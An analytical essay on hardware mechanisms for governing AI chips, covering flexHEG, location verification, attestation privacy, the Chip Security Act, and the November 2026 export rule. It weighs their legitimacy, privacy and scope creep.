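Chipmakers already sell this protection. Petrie and colleagues say it was developed because companies wanted better security for their models and data. They reported in 2025 that the versions on AI chips could not yet protect work spread over several chips. Engineers have also used it to prototype tests of AI models that hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer.

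So a machine whose owner cannot falsify its reports is not inherently illegitimate. But a cloud company chooses to offer confidential computing and gains customers by doing so, while a company that has to accept a regulator's check may gain only permission to buy the chips.

### Limits that owners impose on themselves

An imposed limit serves someone who distrusts the owner, while an owner who adopts a self-binding limit gives up the power to lie so that others will believe its claims. The same hardware can enforce either kind of limit, depending on who controls its ruleset. Petrie and colleagues describe several options for who could control the ruleset in flexHEG.

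| Who decides | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The owner alone | The owner commits its chips to a ruleset for a fixed period and cannot withdraw early | Others may pressure the owner to commit |
| One government | It signs the rules, or licenses particular owners | It can favour its own interests or single out an owner |
| Any one of several governments | A licence from any of them is enough | The most lenient government sets the standard |
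| A majority or quorum of states | Several must sign each change | A state that loses the vote remains bound |

Under the owner-only version, two states could each agree to bind their chips if the other does the same. Neither wants to go first, so they could take turns, each committing a small share of its chips at a time. They could also promise to renew well before their commitments expire, so that a missed renewal would serve as a warning.

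A quorum also limits the most powerful members. If every new rule needed signatures from both the United States and China, neither could use the system to disable the other's data centres. This addresses much of China's complaint about the H20, provided that both sides can inspect the hardware. A quorum would still not bind everyone equally, because a state that makes its own advanced chips could gradually leave by producing ones without the guarantee processor, an option that importing states lack.

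Petrie and colleagues also modelled whether states would keep such an agreement. They found it stable if breaking it gave a state at most a 75% chance of winning the race, states put the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10% or more, and they valued victory less than about 1.5 times as much as the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. If the agreement is worth 1 and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0, breaking it is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a state at those limits gains almost nothing by cheating.

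But Schoen's secret ballot analogy still applies. Once a state can prove what its chips have done, stronger states can demand the proof and treat refusal as evidence of guilt. A limit that owners accept on themselves is voluntary only if they can decline it without serious punishment.

### Five tests of legitimacy

These arguments suggest five tests for any proposed control.

**Legal authority** depends on whether a public body with power over the owner made the rule and whether a court can review it. The Chip Security Act would meet the first condition for American exporters, but Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds does not clearly meet it for anyone. The limits of a state's power are uncertain even within its own borders. Bernabei and colleagues recall that in 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple give it access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone, then hired a private party to break into the phone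 before a court had settled whether it could compel Apple to help.

**Openness.** Can owners and independent experts find out everything the control does? Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG designs to be fully open source, and want inspectors to take sample chips apart to check that they match the published design. This would be much stronger evidence than a company's assurance that its chips contain no backdoor.

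**Appeal.** Can an owner contest a decision before it does serious damage? Doctorow recounts that in 2006 a robotic car park in Hoboken, New Jersey, locked in every car it held during a dispute over its software licence, and the car park's owners paid a bill they believed they did not owe. A data centre whose licence is about to expire would be in a similar position. Doctorow notes that the law on repossessing leased goods requires notice and a chance to answer the claim. A chip licence could follow the same principle and stay valid until any appeal is over.

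A proportionate control restricts only what the danger requires. Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanent "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a bill of rights. Under it, chips without a licence could still work in clusters too small to be dangerous, or run programs already approved as safe. But because the rules are designed to be permanent, authorities could not reliably correct a mistake in them.

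**Reciprocity.** This test asks whether those who make a rule must also obey it. The Chip Security Act would fail, because it covers chips that American companies export but not those they use at home. An export control can be lawful without being reciprocal, but foreign owners then have little reason to see it as a shared safety measure.

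## Can the controls be kept private and narrow?

A control that passes all five tests when it takes effect can still fail them later if it collects more information than its purpose requires or if someone finds a second use for it. This risk is greater for a location check, which has to reveal a location, than for a limit on training, which needs only a yes or no on whether the limit was kept.

| Function | What it must reveal | Who learns it | What can stay on the chip |
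|---|---|---|---|
| Location ping | That a chip is within some distance of a server, and its network address | The operator of the servers, and any regulator that keeps a register | The model, the data and the workload |
| Licence renewal | The chip's identity and, from the frequency of requests, roughly how heavily the owner uses it | The licensor | What the chip computed |
| Compute metering | Whether a total is above or below a limit | The other parties to the agreement | The exact total and each chip's share of it |
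| Checks on a training run | Whether the run followed each rule | A regulator or other states | The model, the training data and the code |

Real products can go beyond these minimums. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, covers more than 100,000 chips and combines reply times with server telemetry, the data servers produce about their own operation. Telemetry can show how busy a data centre is, which isn't needed to locate it.

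Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen but not two neighbouring data centres. Even at that accuracy, a complete set of chip locations would show a rival where a country keeps its computing capacity and roughly how much it has.

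Even yes-or-no answers leak information if someone can ask enough questions. Suppose a developer used between zero and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a training run. A verifier who can choose the threshold can ask whether the total exceeded the midpoint of that range, then the midpoint of the range that remains, and so on. Ten answers narrow the total to a range about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> wide. An agreement that promises to hide the total therefore has to fix the thresholds in advance.

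### Proving that a chip is genuine without identifying it

Trusted computing had a similar privacy problem, because a signature from a unique key identifies the machine. In the Trusted Computing Group's first design, an outside company vouched for each chip under a series of pseudonyms, but that company could link them all to the same chip. In 2004 the cryptographers Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation, which removed the need to trust such a company, and the group added it to its specification. In outline:

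1. The chip generates a secret number, *f*. The issuer, usually the manufacturer, confirms that the chip is genuine and signs *f* without seeing it.
2. When a verifier asks, the chip proves mathematically that it holds a number with the issuer's signature. The proof reveals neither the number nor the signature.
3. The chip also sends a tag, *N* = ζ<sup>*f*</sup>, calculated modulo a large prime so that nobody can feasibly work back from *N* to *f*. If the verifier always uses the same ζ, a given chip always produces the same tag. If ζ is random each time, nobody can link two of the chip's answers.

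This works for checking whether a chip is approved, and it can also help with export controls. If a distributor in Malaysia buys 1,000 chips and the regulator uses a fixed ζ, the regulator should receive 1,000 different tags from the region. If only 940 arrive, 60 chips are missing or broken. One chip cannot stand in for another, because it would produce the same tag twice. If the manufacturer used a separate issuing key for each buyer, the regulator would also know which buyer's chips they were.

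But the regulator could not use a serial number, for example from an invoice or a photograph of a smuggled server, to look up where that chip last replied. That would require a link between the chip's identity and its replies, which direct anonymous attestation is designed to prevent.

The anonymity is also weaker in a data centre than in a home, because a personal computer is one of many millions, while a few thousand AI chips replying from one network address in Johor probably belong to a company well known in the industry. Hiding the workload therefore matters more to these owners than hiding the serial number.

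### Checking compliance on the chip

Regulators may not need to know where chips are. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea that Petrie and colleagues later developed, proposes that each chip check its own compliance, and argues that this removes the need for central chip registries, geolocation and even human inspections.

This could work for a rule about computation. If no chip can be used in a training run above an agreed size, it matters less who has the chips or where they are. But an export control restricts who may have a chip, and smuggling one violates that control even if the chip follows its ruleset perfectly.

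The claim also rests on the strong assumptions that all high-performance AI chips have the mechanism and that there is no technically viable way around it, even for a sophisticated attacker with physical access. Older chips would not have it, so somebody would have to count them or wait for them to wear out. The memo treats the security of the assembly chain as out of scope, but mentions finding and inspecting chip factories and tracing components in transit as possible solutions. These would require, earlier in production, some of the registries and inspections that the memo does away with for finished chips.

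According to the August 2024 memo, a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Ansari's April 2026 assessment still listed flexHEG among the mechanisms without a working prototype. For now, a government that wants to know whether chips have reached China has to ask for their locations.

### How can an owner check the hardware?

These privacy promises all depend on the chip doing only what its published design describes. Schoen raised this problem in 2003, crediting Ruediger Weiss, but offered no solution. He thought it was more serious for cryptographic hardware than for other components, because cryptographic hardware holds important secrets and can leak them through undetectable channels, including attestations.

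An attestation can leak a secret through its signature. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so the same message has many valid signatures. A chip designed to leak a secret could keep producing signatures until the last bit of one matched the next bit of the secret, and send only that one. This takes two attempts per bit on average. After 256 ordinary-looking attestations, anyone who knew the trick would have a 256-bit key. Signature methods that allow only one valid signature per message prevent this, although the chip could still encode information in the timing of its replies.

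The open designs and sample inspections that Petrie and colleagues want would work better with inspectors from several countries than from one, because countries worry about different faults. A buyer fears a hidden off-switch, while a rival state fears that the buyer has weakened the tamper protection.

Inspecting a random sample of chips is much better at deterring a universal backdoor than at finding a few chips altered for a particular customer. If a manufacturer put the same hidden function in every chip, inspectors would need to examine only one, provided they could recognise the function among tens of billions of transistors. If one chip in a thousand were altered, a random sample of 100 would include an altered chip only about 10% of the time. Inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance, and would probably destroy most of those chips.

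A manufacturer might publish the design of the small security processor, but for commercial reasons it is unlikely to publish the design of the rest of the chip, where someone could also hide a function. Inspecting the silicon also does not show what the next firmware update will do. The flexHEG memo proposes requiring several parties to sign each update, which would partly address this problem.

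### Reporting, disabling and updating

Two design choices largely determine how far a control can grow: whether it can stop the chip or only report on it, and whether anyone can change the control after the sale.

| | Fixed in silicon | Changeable by firmware or software |
|---|---|---|
| **Only reports** | The chip signs a timed reply. Nobody can add a new measurement, but nobody can repair a flaw either. | Monitoring software checks locations now, and an update could add details of workloads or customers. |
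| **Can disable** | A licence circuit stops the chip when its allowance runs out. The circuit never changes, but the licensor can attach new conditions to renewal. | A flexHEG ruleset can block any computation that the processor can recognise, and whoever holds the signing keys can rewrite it. |

Fixing a licence circuit in silicon gives less protection against broader controls than it seems to, because the licensor can still add conditions for granting a licence. A licence issued to stop smuggling could later depend on a customer list or a safety audit without any change to the chip.

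The flexHEG memo proposes the most powerful combination. It calls for "maximum flexibility" so that decision-makers can write new rules without new hardware, and its possible rules range from limits on training to encrypted models that only approved chips can use. There is good reason for this flexibility, since nobody knows which rules AI will need in five years, and a threshold fixed in silicon today could soon be useless or absurdly strict. But it also means that owners who accept the hardware don't yet know which rules it will enforce.

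Protection against tampering can also disable a chip. The memo suggests a charge of nanothermite, a fast-burning metal powder, that would permanently destroy the device if someone opened it. To stop an attacker from cutting the power first, the charge could go off whenever power fails, but the chips would then need electricity even during shipping. A flexHEG device built only to report would still contain a charge that could destroy it, and a flat battery might set it off.

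Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, has argued on his own site that software may often be enough where others propose special hardware. Nvidia's tool supports the argument, at least for owners who cooperate. Software is also easier to remove when an agreement ends, but it is easier to extend too. A hostile owner has a better chance of defeating software, so Heim's argument applies best where the regulator already has some reason to trust the owner.

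### What the Chip Security Act's clause can prevent

The Chip Security Act's supporters point to a clause on disabling functions. FDD Action, which backed the bill, said in March that the clause ensures required mechanisms do not affect how chips function (*Action Alert*, 2026). The clause was still there on 28 June, when Huizenga offered the Act as an amendment in the House (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Negotiators could still change the clause in the final defence bill.

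The clause bars reading the Act as directing the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause does not forbid kill switches or geofencing, and the same list preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law.

A chipmaker might also struggle to enforce the clause. The amendment makes the Act subject to a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts export-control functions from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies. A chipmaker could therefore sue only on narrower grounds, which counts against the Act on the test of legal authority.

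The clause is still useful while the hardware does not exist, because leaving an off-switch out of chips is a much stronger safeguard than promising not to use one. Under the clause, Commerce is not instructed to have disabling functions built, and another provision does the same for location checks that need physical changes to chips. If manufacturers build no off-switch, a future government that wants one must wait for a new generation of chips, and CNAS's estimate for secure hardware suggests that would take years. Once chips contain an off-switch, a later Congress could quickly authorise its use, and an intruder could use it without authorisation.

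### How attestation spread on computers and phones

Attestation on personal devices gives some evidence of what happens once the hardware is widespread. In 2021 Microsoft began requiring a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, for Windows 11, mainly citing protection against attackers. Game companies could then rely on most new PCs having one. In October 2025 Electronic Arts released *Battlefield 6*, which will not run on a PC unless Secure Boot is switched on. Secure Boot checks the software that starts the machine. Activision's *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* followed in November and required both Secure Boot and the security chip, with a remote server verifying the settings.

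Phones have gone further. Google's Play Integrity service lets an app's developer check whether a phone is genuine and runs certified software. In May 2025 Google began using keys held in hardware for its main checks on recent Android phones, which made the checks harder to fool. Owners who install an alternative version of Android may be unable to use a banking app, even if their version is secure, because Google has not certified it. This resembles Schoen's example of the bank and the browser.

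Not all of this is mission creep. Schoen listed preventing cheating in games among attestation's benefits in 2003, so nobody concealed that use, and many players want it. The record does show that a second use becomes cheap to add once somebody has paid to install the hardware for the first.

Attestation did not spread everywhere, either. In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request an attestation about a visitor's browser and device. Browser developers and digital rights groups objected, and Google dropped the plan that November in favour of a narrower tool for media embedded in Android apps.

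### The export rule of November 2026

Chip controls expanded on 19 November 2026, when a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two main extensions.

- **Remote access.** Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together.
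- **More countries.** Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with American headquarters.

BIS (2026) presented the rule as closing a loophole. A Chinese company that cannot buy chips can rent the same chips in Malaysia, and the agency wanted to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. On this reading, the purpose has not changed since 2022, and a control that ignored rented chips would achieve little.

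The other reading is that the control now reaches much further. It once covered where a chip went and who received it, and now also covers who the owner's customers are. It applies even if the owner changes customers after the export or the current holder took no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

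Both readings seem right. The US government regarded the old rule as incomplete, and its aim is the same, but a data centre owner in Malaysia who bought chips under that rule still has a new obligation.

This expanded the law but changed nothing inside any chip. It may create pressure to change chips later, because a location ping cannot show who is renting one. Huizenga's text would already have Commerce, in its first assessment, look for ways to verify whether chips have been illegally "diverted or accessed", although the requirement that follows covers only diversion. Detecting illegal access would mean monitoring customers or workloads, which would reveal much more than a location.

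Nvidia's monitoring shows a third way that controls can grow, in which neither the law nor the basic function has to change. Within a year, it went from an optional tool for managing equipment to a condition of doing business. Even before the requirement for neoclouds, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

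### Controls that shrank

The November rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Biden administration had issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and restricted exports of certain model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments.

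The Chip Security Act has become narrower too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* criticised a version that would have required Commerce to assess functions for checking a chip's workload, slowing the chip down or switching it off. Huizenga's text names none of these, although it lets the Secretary examine "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use. Rehman notes that the original bill said Commerce "shall" require any improved mechanisms it found appropriate, while the committee's version says "may". Reports of failed checks were compulsory in the committee's version but are optional in Huizenga's.

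So the controls won't necessarily expand. But in the American cases, much of the pressure to narrow them came from large companies and allied governments, which have lobbyists and diplomats. A small cloud company in Thailand has neither, so it would depend on limits that others had written into the rules or the hardware.

### Limits on later uses

The most reliable way to limit the controls is to build a chip that reports only what the present rule requires and cannot disable itself. If a control must be updatable, the designers can require that each change carry several signatures and be published before it takes effect. Neither measure stops a regulator from reusing data the chip has already sent.

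That data needs its own rules. Huizenga's text would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip exported, and it sets no date for deleting an entry. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. Verifying a treaty may well be a better purpose than enforcing export controls, but owners who accepted tracking to prevent smuggling would not have agreed to it. Congress could require a new vote before anyone used the record for another purpose. It could also have Commerce delete entries after a few years, which would still give investigators time to trace most diversions.
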